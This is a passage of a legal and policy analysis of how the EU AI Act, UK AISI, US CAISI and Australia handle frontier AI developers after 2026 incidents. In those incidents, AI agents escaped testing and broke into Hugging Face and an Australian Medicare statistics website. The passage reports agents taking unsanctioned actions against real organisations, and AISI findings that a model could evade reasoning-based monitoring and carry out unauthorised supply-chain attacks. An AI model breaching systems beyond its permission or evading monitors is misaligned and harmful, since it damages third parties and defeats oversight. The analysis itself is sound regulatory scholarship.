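The Act contains no test based on this comparison. A company does not supply a model "in the course of a commercial activity" by losing control of it. Scannell called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company puts an agent into service when the agent escapes. In any case, the Act uses "putting into service" for AI systems, while its duties for models depend on placing them on the market.

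The official's answer also creates a problem of timing, because a company has to take precautions before a model escapes. If the Act applied only once a model had escaped, OpenAI could not have broken it by failing to consider beforehand that its models might get out. The Commission could ask only whether OpenAI reported the attack and limited the damage.

Yet the planned proceedings may rest on that earlier failure. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg about a possible failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemptions. This theory works only if the duty to assess risk already applied during the research. The Commission could reconcile it with the official's statement by arguing that the duty applies throughout, but that it chooses to enforce it only when a model escapes. The official said "won't enforce", which is different from saying that the Act doesn't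 apply.

### Four cases

The answer depends a lot on where the model is on sale and who uses it. The table assumes that each model is above the compute threshold and breaks out while its developer is testing its hacking skills.

| The model | Duties that plausibly apply | How sure one can be |
|---|---|---|
| Already sold in the EU | All the duties in Article 55, including risk assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports | Fairly sure |
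| An unreleased successor, intended for the EU | Notification now, and risk assessment by the time of release | Fairly sure of these, but unsure whether Article 55 applies to the test itself |
| Offered only outside the EU | None, unless the model reaches the EU inside another product | Fairly sure |
| Used only by the company's own staff | Possibly all of them, depending on what the staff use it for | Unsure |

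If the model is already sold in the EU, the exemption for testing before release no longer applies, so the company must assess the risk of an escape and report a serious incident. The company might argue that it was testing a different version, perhaps with fewer safeguards or more tools than customers get. This argument would fail under the Commission's guidelines if both versions came from the same pre-training run, though a court could disagree. Models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

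The Commission's easiest route to a case against OpenAI is through Sol, the company's flagship model. According to The Next Web, Sol was one of two OpenAI models that took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and it was presumably on sale in the EU by then. But OpenAI's technical report says that an "internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role" (quoted in Andrš, 2026, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*). OpenAI could accept that the Act covered Sol and still argue that a model the Act didn't cover had carried out most of the attack.

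If an unreleased successor comes from the same pre-training run as a model on sale, the Commission will regard the two as one model, and the duties for the model on sale apply to both. If it comes from a new run, it is a new model. The company should still have notified the Commission, but whether Article 55 covers the test depends on how a court reconciles "development" with the exemptions. The Commission would therefore want to know which run produced OpenAI's research model.

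Whether the AI Act applied to Anthropic's Mythos 5 may depend on the dates. Anthropic gave the model to approved partners in June, and some of the tests it later reviewed were from April. If Mythos 5 broke into another organisation before June, it was still unreleased. If the break-in came later, Anthropic could still argue that releasing the model to selected partners did not place it on the EU market.

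**A model offered only outside the EU.** If a model sold only in the United States breaks into a German company's website, the harm occurs in the EU but the developer has placed nothing on the EU market. The Act does cover some foreign companies when "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union", but that rule concerns systems and does not bring a model under Chapter V. The Commission official's test goes well beyond the Act's text, because it would cover this case based on the effect on the EU market. The Commission could still hold a signatory to the Code, as it tried to do in April over Mythos, but it could not fine a company solely for breaking the Code.

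Under the guidelines, a developer also normally counts as having placed its model on the EU market if another company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU. To avoid this, the developer has to clearly exclude the EU when it supplies the model.

Pistillo discusses in the most detail whether the Act covers a model that only the developer's staff use, and finds two ways to bring such a model under it. One is to read "use on the Union market" as including use in the developer's own business. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support, since they list use for "internal processes" among their examples of placing a model on the market. But Pistillo doubts that this is the natural meaning of the phrase.

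He finds the other argument more persuasive. Under Recital 97, a company that integrates its model into its own AI system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Staff rarely use a model on its own, because it needs an interface and tools. If Tern gave its Dublin engineers a coding assistant based on an unreleased model, the Act could therefore apply to that model. It is less clear whether the Act would apply if only staff in California used the assistant.

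A court might reject this argument because it relies on a recital. Article 2(1)(a) refers to putting systems into service but not to putting models into service, and a recital cannot override an article. The recital also makes an exception for models used in "purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or a service" to others, provided that nobody's rights are affected. This exception would probably cover an assistant that takes the minutes of meetings. It would not cover one that ranks job applicants, because that affects their rights, and it might not cover one that writes most of the code in Tern's products, because the assistant might be essential to providing those products.

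Tern might also rely on the exemption for scientific research. Pistillo compares it with REACH, the EU's chemicals law, which distinguishes scientific research from research aimed at developing a product. REACH defines scientific research as work done under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, a model that Tern trained only to study how models deceive people could be exempt, while one that helps Tern build its next product would not be. The comparison helps distinguish research by its purpose, but it is less helpful on scale because models have no obvious equivalent of a tonne. Companies could point instead to the General Data Protection Regulation, whose recitals count applied and privately funded research as scientific research.

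Even if the Act covers internal use, Pistillo reads Article 2(8) as exempting research and testing done before the company starts using the model internally. For OpenAI's research model, the Commission would therefore want to find out whether staff were already using it in July for work other than testing.

### Can the Commission punish what happened in July?

The attack on Hugging Face ended on 13 July 2026, 20 days before the Commission's powers took effect. Providers' duties had applied since August 2025, so if the Act covered the tests, the companies could already have been breaking it.

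The Commission can probably investigate July's events without much legal difficulty. EU courts normally apply new procedural rules at once, even to earlier facts, so the Commission can ask for documents from July. It can also request measures, because these concern what the company does in future.

A fine is harder to justify. The Act's chapter on penalties began to apply on 2 August 2025 "with the exception of Article 101", which covers fines for model providers. Legislators therefore gave the companies a year in which breaking these duties carried no fine. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights forbids a heavier penalty than the one that applied when someone committed an offence, and EU courts have applied that principle to competition fines. OpenAI could argue that the applicable fine in July was zero.

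The Commission could reply that model providers knew the fines were coming because the Act had set them out in 2024. In *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005), the Court of Justice allowed the Commission to apply stricter fining guidelines to older cartels because the companies could have foreseen the change. But the Commission already had the power to fine those companies when they broke the law, whereas it had no power to fine model providers in July 2026. The judgment therefore only partly supports the Commission's argument, and a fine based solely on conduct in July 2026 would be risky.

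The Commission would have a safer case against an infringement that continued after it gained its powers on 2 August. OpenAI would have committed such an infringement if it was still selling Sol on that date without having properly assessed the risk that the model might escape. The July attack would then be evidence that the assessment was inadequate. The companies' answers about what they changed after the incidents may show which weaknesses remained on 2 August.

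The same applies to reporting. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible for the attack. If the attack counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, the Code required a first report within five days, by 25 July, and an update by 22 August. The Commission would have trouble fining OpenAI for missing the July deadline, especially as the AI Office had promised signatories some leniency until 2 August, but less trouble fining it for missing the August one.

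### What a decision would have to settle

If the Commission opens proceedings and wants to impose a fine, its decision would have to answer several questions that it has so far avoided:

- which models took part in each attack, and whether each was on the EU market that day
- whether a new version counts as the same model as the one on sale
- whether the duty to assess risks from "development" covers a model that never reaches the market
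- whether internal use can count as placing a model on the market
- which conduct continued after 2 August 2026.

Most of the facts can come only from the companies. The Commission could avoid the third and fourth questions by limiting its case to models already on sale. That would make a fine easier to defend in court, but it would not settle whether the Act applies to internal models, including the one with the broadest role in the Hugging Face attack.

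A company could also bring these questions to court by refusing to give information about an unreleased model, arguing that it is not the "provider" of a model it has never placed on the market. The Commission would then have to fine the company for refusing, and the company could challenge the fine. OpenAI and Anthropic answered the requests they received, so this route is unlikely to produce a ruling soon.

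Lagodinsky wants the Commission to explain its reading of the exemption as soon as possible. New guidelines could do this within months but would not bind the courts. He told MLex that if the exemption proves too broad, legislators would have to amend the Act, because the risk begins as soon as the technology exists, even before a company releases it.

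## How do the United Kingdom, the United States and Australia engage the same developers?

None of the three countries has a national law like the AI Act that lets it demand a model for testing. The British and American governments still test many advanced models before release because the companies agree to it. Australia fared worse, receiving a report from OpenAI 83 days after one of the company's AI agents broke into a government website.

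### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The British government created the AI Security Institute (AISI), originally the AI Safety Institute, in November 2023. No act of Parliament lets AISI demand a model, so it relies on a testing agreement made at the Bletchley Park AI summit that month and on later agreements with individual companies. By May 2024, AISI had tested one model before its release and reported "real engagement" from the leading companies.

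In August 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but did not rule out a law, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

AISI got access to Claude Mythos Preview early enough to publish results within two weeks of Anthropic's announcement on 7 April. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test, one of which used "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which a model breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Mythos completed 73% of the expert-level tasks.

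The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to take over the whole network, which it did in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But no one was defending the network, and Mythos was not penalised for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

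Anthropic later gave AISI a newer version. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that the newer version took over the same network in 6 of 10 attempts. It also completed a second simulation, which the earlier version had failed to complete, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI published these results on 13 May, while the European Commission was still asking Anthropic for information.

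AISI calls its first round of tests "pre-deployment testing". This may mean that AISI had Mythos before Anthropic's partners did, or only that the public didn't have it yet.

### What AISI saw of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI published AISI's first results on GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, the day it began releasing the model. They were in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's own account of the model's safety. AISI had examined whether people could still monitor Astra by reading its written reasoning.

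Astra followed a constraint on its reasoning in 93% of samples when AISI told it to, compared with 48% for OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also much better at solving maths problems without writing out any reasoning. AISI concluded that these abilities could help the model evade monitoring, but it did not test whether Astra does so.

AISI seems to have had deep access in one respect, since it commented on Astra's raw reasoning and not just on the summaries that users see. But it had limited testing time and could not finish its tests of Astra as an agent. AISI had also planned to use reasoning summaries to monitor the model during its cyber tests, but up to 80% of these summaries were missing in long simulated cyberattacks.

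AISI published a further evaluation of its own on 28 September, 25 days after OpenAI began rolling out Astra. It found that in simulations Astra carried out unauthorised "supply-chain" attacks, which reach a target through software the target relies on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The Next Web reports that AISI tested a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, and that Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol.

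Deep access also creates risks for the tester. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled, to find out what they can do. During one such test, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. According to eWEEK, the models were Mythos 5 and Sol, and AISI found no resulting harm. OpenAI says AISI had told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. AISI has since tightened its security.

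### The United States: agreements without an approval step

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. It announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026. Meta, which has also stayed out of the EU's Code of Practice, is not among the five companies.

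CAISI can now test the companies' models before and after release, and had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, some on models unreleased at the time. Developers often give it versions with weaker safeguards or none. Staff from other government agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Classified testing matters for questions such as whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, because the people who know the answers may not be able to discuss them elsewhere.

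CAISI announced no terms that oblige a company to submit every model, to wait for the results before releasing one or to fix what the testers find, though the contracts may contain stricter terms. It expects the agreements to lead to "voluntary product improvements". CAISI also has no permanent basis in law, as Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* points out, so a future administration could reorganise or close it without asking Congress. Its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about his links to Anthropic, his former employer.

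On 3 August, the White House said it had finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the framework covers the models' hacking capabilities. But *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) notes that the government did not disclose the document, the metrics or when companies would start to use the framework. *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) later reported that the framework was still secret. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what a company has agreed to when it takes part.

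Calling US testing "voluntary" also needs some caution, because the government can pressure companies in other ways. In March, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. In June, the government made Anthropic suspend access to two models. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a post on a personal blog, quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as telling Axios in September that the administration trusted Anthropic because it had "done what we asked". Neither dispute was about refusing a CAISI test, so they don't show that the government would punish a refusal. But a company that depends on government contracts and export decisions may still not feel free to refuse.

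### Australia: an email to a public inbox

Australia's case concerns an incident rather than a test. In June 2026, OpenAI asked an internal agent without the usual safeguards of a public model to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute, then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. This happened early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States).

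The agent read parts of the site's internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file on the server. It retrieved some non-public data, but OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patients' records.

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November at a senator's request:

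- By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident. It came across it in a review of billions of past agent runs, which the company began after the attack on Hugging Face.
- On 10 September, another 29 days later, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. It used an address for security tips from the public.
- On 11 September, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff noticed it in a daily check of the inbox.
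- On 15 September, they confirmed the vulnerability.
- The Prime Minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public in late September. On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney and began with an apology. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend.

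Kwon conceded that OpenAI should have contacted ministers directly. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* quotes him as saying that staff had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts. He said the company would now notify those affected even before it fully understood an incident. It had also begun to monitor training in real time, with an alarm for unexpected internet use, and had reported a later breach in New South Wales within 48 hours. Kwon said OpenAI would support mandatory disclosure because it would set "clear expectations". The Australian government is considering AI safety legislation for 2027.

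A reporting duty would have shortened only part of the delay. If the deadline ran from the day the company found the breach, as the EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches does, OpenAI would have had to report by about 17 August. That would have cut more than three weeks from the delay, but not the 54 days before OpenAI had recorded anything. A law could also name the office that receives such reports, so Services Australia would not have had to search its inbox. The EU's rules do name one, but it is the AI Office in Brussels, and the Code's deadlines are for telling that office, not the organisation that the model broke into.

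### The four compared

| | EU | United Kingdom | United States | Australia (Medicare case) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of access | Companies' consent so far, though the Commission has had a legal power since 2 August 2026 | Companies' consent | Companies' consent, through agreements with CAISI | No access to the model, only OpenAI's own report |
| Timing | ENISA had Mythos 5 three months after its release to partners, and Astra within a week of release | Results on Mythos Preview within two weeks of its announcement, and on Astra on the day of release | Before and after release | 83 days after the breach |
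| Who tests | ENISA so far; Commission staff or appointed experts in a formal evaluation | AISI | CAISI, with staff from other agencies | OpenAI reviewed its own records, and Services Australia checked the website |
| What the public can read | No results yet | AISI's posts and reports, and sections of companies' system cards | Some results, including joint reports with AISI | OpenAI's email, official correspondence and evidence to parliament |
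| If the company refuses | Nothing if the request is informal, but a possible fine if it is formal | No legal penalty | No penalty in the announced terms, but possible political pressure | No penalty under a dedicated AI law |

### Do voluntary arrangements get earlier and deeper access?

Supporters of voluntary testing can point to Mythos. AISI published its first results on the model in April and was running Mythos 5 by early August at the latest, while ENISA did not get any version until September. But the gap between the two bodies depends a lot on the company. It was much smaller with OpenAI, because ENISA had Astra about a week after its release.

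There is a stronger case that the UK's AISI and the US's CAISI have deeper access to models than the EU does. Both test models with safeguards removed, and AISI has also tried to defeat the monitoring systems that AI companies use internally. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, may have received Mythos 5 with its safeguards in place.

But the EU's access was voluntary too, so this does not show that voluntary arrangements work better than legal powers. All of these governments asked for access, and some got more than others.

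Technical staff probably explain part of the difference. AISI had more than 30 technical researchers by May 2024, and that October it described its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. The AI Office's head of AI safety arrived only in 2025. A company that gives AISI a model can expect to learn about flaws its own staff missed. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* says that AISI's findings help companies to strengthen their safeguards and decide about releases. In early 2026, the AI Office had less to offer companies in return for access to their models.

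A developer that fears theft also has good reason to prefer a partner with security arrangements already in place. CAISI can test in classified settings, and AISI works with Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, whereas the Commission and Anthropic were still negotiating a framework for secure access in June. However, AISI's own incident suggests that such arrangements don't remove the risk.

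The companies' nationality helps to explain CAISI's position, because all five of its partners are American or, in Google DeepMind's case, belong to an American group, and the US government can restrict whom they share models with. Nationality does not explain AISI's access in the same way, since Britain is also a foreign country to the United States. The two countries' close security relationship may have made approval easier, but neither AISI nor Anthropic has said whether AISI needed the permission that Anthropic said it needed for the EU.

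The law could still have made Anthropic more cautious with the AI Office. AISI cannot fine anyone, so a company that shows it a dangerous flaw is not giving evidence to its regulator, whereas the AI Office would soon be able to use such evidence. OpenAI's behaviour counts against this explanation, because it offered the AI Office its models in May, even though it knew that fines would be possible from August.

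Australia's experience suggests that companies are not automatically more open with a government that has no power to punish them. Australia had no AI Act and is a close ally of the United States, and its safety institute had signed a cooperation agreement with AISI in May. OpenAI still waited 29 days after recording the breach before it told anyone there. Reporting an embarrassing incident is different from offering a model for tests, so the case is weak evidence about access to models.

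Britain may provide a better comparison. If Parliament makes testing before release compulsory, AISI will have the same staff and relationships as before, so any change in what companies show it will be easier to attribute to the law.

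## What can informal engagement not do?

In informal talks, the AI Office learns only what a company is willing to share. The office cannot use them to check the company's account or hold the company to a promise, and few outsiders learn what the two sides discussed. The AI Act's formal powers could overcome some of these limits, but using them takes staff, time and some willingness to displease the US government.

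### Checking what a company says

Suppose Tern, the fictional developer, says in a meeting that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just below the threshold for systemic risk. The office could check that figure against the hardware:

training compute = chips × operations per second per chip × share of capacity used × seconds

If Tern's cloud bills show 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second and running at 40% of capacity for 60 days, the total is

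10,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × (60 × 86,400) = 2.1 × 10^25

This is more than twice the threshold. The bills wouldn't prove that Tern had lied, because it may have used some of the chips for testing or for other models. But without them the office wouldn't know there was anything to ask about, and Tern can decline to produce them in an informal meeting, whereas it has to answer a request under Article 91.

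Defenders of informal talks can reply that the office must learn that the bills exist before it can request them. A formal request has to specify what the Commission wants, and an official who has spent an hour with Tern's engineers will write a better one. Something similar seems to have happened after the summer's incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered documents, and the office reportedly found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

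Informal engagement works only if the AI Office can follow it with a formal request, which it could not do before August 2026. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026) reports that the office and its outside evaluators had struggled for months to get access to some advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos. The Commission has promised a blueprint for "structured access" to such models.

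The office has also hired independent researchers, including some from METR, to help with supervision, according to 24 Chasa's *Страхове от AI разтърсиха Силициевата долина, Европа обаче остава спокойна*, a Bulgarian account of a Politico article. METR also investigated the attack on Hugging Face, so its staff know some of the evidence first-hand. But OpenAI had brought METR in, so what METR could see depended on what OpenAI agreed to show it.

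### What an official's word is worth

A company that follows informal advice may want to rely on it later. If an engineer at the AI Office had told Tern that its hacking test "looks adequate", Tern could answer a later fine by arguing that the Commission had created a legitimate expectation. In *Branco v Commission* (2005), the EU's General Court set three conditions for this:

- an authorised and reliable source gave precise, unconditional and consistent assurances
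- the assurances could reasonably lead the person who received them to expect something
- the assurances complied with the law.

"Looks adequate" would probably not meet the first condition, because it is an opinion and an engineer cannot commit the Commission. Tern would be in a much better position with a letter from the office's director promising that the Commission would not fine it for using that test before a certain date.

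Even the director's letter cannot release Tern from Article 55. The Commission can presumably promise not to impose a fine, since the Act lets it choose whether to do so, but a letter telling Tern to ignore a systemic risk would fail the third condition. An assurance from a national authority would be weaker still. The Court of Justice held in *Schenker* (2013) that companies could not escape a competition fine on the ground that a national authority or a lawyer had wrongly considered their conduct lawful.

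Informal promises don't bind the company either. In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and that Anthropic could in theory have ignored the request. The government's leverage was the threat of a worse relationship. The AI Office has some similar leverage, since a company that breaks its word can expect a formal request. To make a promise legally binding, the Commission needs to use the commitments procedure in Article 93.

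### Why courts rarely get involved

The EU courts can annul only acts that have binding legal effects. In *IBM v Commission* (1981), IBM challenged the Commission's decision to open a competition case and the document setting out its objections. The Court of Justice refused to hear the case because both were steps towards a final decision, which IBM could challenge.

Advice in a meeting is even further from a decision. If the AI Office suggested that Tern delay a release by a month, and Tern agreed, Tern would have no decision to challenge. But judges look at the substance of a document, so Tern could challenge a letter that gave an order, whatever its heading. Tern could also claim damages, but it would have to prove a sufficiently serious breach of the law and that the breach, not its own choice, caused the loss.

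A company can at least ignore the advice and wait for a formal decision that it can challenge in court, but people outside the talks don't have that option. If a safety group thinks the office was too lenient with Tern, it has no decision to challenge. It can complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies, but the Ombudsman's recommendations are not binding.

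### What outsiders can find out

When a regulator talks to developers only in private, outsiders can hardly tell whether it is doing anything. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained about the attack on Hugging Face in July, saying "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Days later, Commission officials said that OpenAI had told them before making its role public. If both accounts are right, the Commission knew and the Parliament's lead negotiator didn't. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that the Digital SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, called Europe's response "silence".

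Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens, and anyone who lives or has a registered office in the EU, a right to ask for documents that the Commission holds, including those it received from companies. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. An applicant who is refused can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then go to the General Court or the Ombudsman.

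The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would harm public security. It must also refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or investigations, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest.

| What someone asks for | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Dates of meetings and the organisations present | Release, with junior officials' names blacked out |
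| Minutes of a meeting about what a measure in the Code means | Partial release |
| Test results that a company volunteered | Mostly a refusal, to protect commercial interests and perhaps public security |
| Letters about an incident that the Commission is investigating | A refusal, at least until the investigation ends |
| A phone call of which nobody made a note | Nothing, because there is no document |

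For some kinds of file, such as cartel files, the courts let the Commission presume, without examining each document, that disclosure would do harm. The Commission will probably claim the same presumption for investigations of AI models, though no court seems to have ruled on this.

Text messages can count as documents too. In May 2025, the General Court ruled for *The New York Times*, which had asked for messages between Commission President Ursula von der Leyen and the head of Pfizer. The court held that the Commission had to give a credible explanation for not having the messages, not just say that it didn't have them. Officials who text a developer about a model therefore cannot count on the exchange staying private, but the ruling is of little help to someone requesting the messages if nobody kept them.

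Secrecy also has a purpose, since Tern would be unlikely to tell the office about an unrepaired weakness if a newspaper could ask for the minutes the next day. Formal procedures under the AI Act aren't much more open. Outsiders would gain more if the Commission published short summaries of both its talks and its formal steps.

### Who gets heard

Unlike a start-up with one lawyer, OpenAI and Google can afford staff who do little but talk to regulators. Critics raised this problem while experts were still drafting the Code of Practice. 5Rights Foundation's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) cites a report in which Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, accused large technology companies of using "privileged access" to weaken the rules on advanced AI.

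The companies also influence which risks officials worry about. In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation and independent testing. Experts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the two companies seemed to be trying to set the terms of their own oversight (*Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety*, 2026). One of them, Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of human extinction drew attention away from present harms such as military uses of AI. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years.

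Some of the AI Office's expertise comes from the industry. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian account of another Politico article, reports that a leading member of the safety unit came from Google and that a former member had tested OpenAI's models as a contractor. Nothing suggests that either favoured a former employer or client, and the office needs people who know how developers work. But people who learned to test models inside the industry may share the industry's view of what counts as a good test.

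But formal procedures don't solve the problem of cost. A small company can handle a phone call more easily than proceedings in which only outside lawyers and experts may see the full file. The Commission has also promised particular consideration to companies releasing their first model with systemic risk. The main disadvantage for small companies arises earlier, when the AI Office and the large developers settle what the rules mean in practice.

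### Two theories of regulatory talk

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite explained when persuasion works. Some companies want to obey the law, and they become resentful and secretive if a regulator starts with threats. Others obey only when it benefits them, and they exploit a regulator that never goes beyond persuasion. The regulator can't reliably tell them apart in advance, so it should begin with persuasion, get tougher if a company doesn't cooperate, and relax again when it does.

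Ayres and Braithwaite drew this as a pyramid, with persuasion at the base, then warnings and penalties, and the loss of a licence at the top. The severe sanction at the top lets the regulator rely mostly on persuasion, as long as companies believe it would escalate if persuasion failed. The steps in between are important because companies would not believe a threat to shut them down over a minor breach, such as filing a form late.

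A simple calculation shows the difference for a company that thinks only about money. It gains from skipping a safety test unless

chance of a fine × size of the fine > money saved

Suppose a company would save €30 million by skipping the test and releasing its model earlier. If its turnover is €20 billion, the Commission could fine it up to €600 million. If the company expected the maximum fine, a 5% chance of being fined would deter it. Before August 2026, the Commission could not fine it at all, so only the prospect of future fines, concern for its reputation or its own principles could have stopped it.

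The theory therefore predicts that willing companies would have cooperated in the year before August 2026 and that others would have done little until fines were near. The record roughly fits this. Most leading Western developers signed the Code, but Meta refused, and more than 30 companies stayed out of the informal talks. Fines alone explain OpenAI's offer of model access in May less well, but the company also had commercial reasons to make it.

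After August, Ayres and Braithwaite would expect the Commission to escalate when companies' answers fell short and to ease off when companies fixed the problems. Matthieu Delescluse, the head of the safety unit, described something similar early in 2026. According to tportal, he said the unit was talking to most of the leading developers and could move on to formal requests, access to models, corrective measures and, as a last resort, fines. The two rounds of requests fit this approach. Proceedings would also fit if the companies had withheld something or the breach was serious, but Ayres and Braithwaite would warn against punishing companies that had reported the incidents and already fixed the causes.

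In *Regulatory Conversations* (2002), the British legal scholar Julia Black examined how regulators, companies and others work out in their discussions what rules mean. A word such as "appropriate" settles little by itself, but people who discuss it regularly develop a shared understanding of it, which then guides their decisions. Those with more power or expertise have more influence over that understanding, and people who take no part in the discussions may find it hard to follow or dispute.

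On this account, the year before August 2026 mattered even without fines, because the office and the companies were deciding what good compliance looked like. For example, the office took the position on 17 July that signatories may use "marginal risk" clauses only in exceptional cases. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect calculating companies to take this more seriously from 2 August, when the Commission could back it with sanctions. Black's account suggests it could immediately change what signatories considered acceptable. Comparing the companies' Frameworks from before and after August might show who is right, but the AI Office holds the unredacted versions.

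Black's account also predicts misunderstandings with companies that stayed out of the talks. For example, some may have thought they could ignore the "simple" requests of August 2026, whereas a company in regular contact with the office could have asked whether this was true.

To counter regulators growing too close to companies, Ayres and Braithwaite proposed giving public interest groups the regulator's information, a place in the negotiations and the same right as the regulator to sue companies. The AI Act gives such groups none of these. Its advisory forum includes civil society, but the forum does not sit in on talks with developers.

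### How long the Digital Services Act took

The Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, shows how quickly it can move from questions to penalties. X, Elon Musk's social network, received both the first formal request for information and the first fine.

| Date | Step | Days since the request |
|---|---|---|
| 12 October 2023 | Request for information | 0 |
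| 18 December 2023 | Proceedings open | 67 |
| 12 July 2024 | Preliminary findings | 274 |
| 5 December 2025 | Fine of €120 million | 785 |

The fine covered only X's misleading blue checkmarks, its advertising records and its treatment of researchers. The first request had followed reports of terrorist content and disinformation, and the Commission was still investigating that part of the case when it imposed the fine.

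If enforcement of the AI Act followed the same timetable, starting from the first requests on 24 August 2026, the first fine would come on 17 October 2028. By then, developers would probably have replaced the models involved several times. By 4 December, 102 days after those requests, the Commission had not announced any proceedings, so it was already behind this timetable. A single case is a weak basis for a forecast, though. OpenAI and Anthropic have admitted the basic facts of the incidents, which could save time, but no court has yet interpreted the Act's rules on models.

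The case over TikTok's rewards programme moved much faster. On 22 April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings and threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok suspended it two days later, and its commitments became binding 105 days after proceedings opened. This is good evidence for Ayres and Braithwaite, because the company gave way when a specific sanction was close. It also suggests that a quick result depends on what the company has at stake. Dropping one programme was a much smaller loss for TikTok than withdrawing its main model would be for an AI company.

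Christoph argues that the early cases made other platforms take the law more seriously even before anyone paid a fine. This is plausible, but he does not measure the effect. He also notes that the Commission's team for online platforms was larger than the AI Office's and had years of experience with competition cases.

The Commission can also use the platform law against AI products. In January 2026, it opened an investigation into X over sexually explicit images made with the chatbot Grok (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The Commission did not have to wait for its AI Act powers to do this, but the investigation concerned the platform, not the safety of the model itself.

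### Staff and money

In July, a Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 staff, with 38 in the safety unit and 34 in the regulation and compliance unit. The Next Web puts the safety unit at 36. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* quotes Virkkunen as telling the Parliament in June that the unit had more than 40 staff, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

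The total number of staff is about what the Commission had planned. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI office to employ more than 140* reported the target in May 2024, before Mythos was publicly known. But Pour Demain's minimum for 2030 is 160 people for general-purpose models alone, about four times the size of the safety unit.

The Commission has proposed 38 more posts. Associated Press' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) describes them as already coming, but Soares reports that they still depended on the EU's 2027 budget. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* says that the two units will share about 40 new posts. Even if all 38 went to the safety unit, it would grow only from 38 to 76 people, less than half of Pour Demain's figure. Thirty models could soon pass the compute threshold, and the unit's current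 staff would then amount to about 1.3 people per model.

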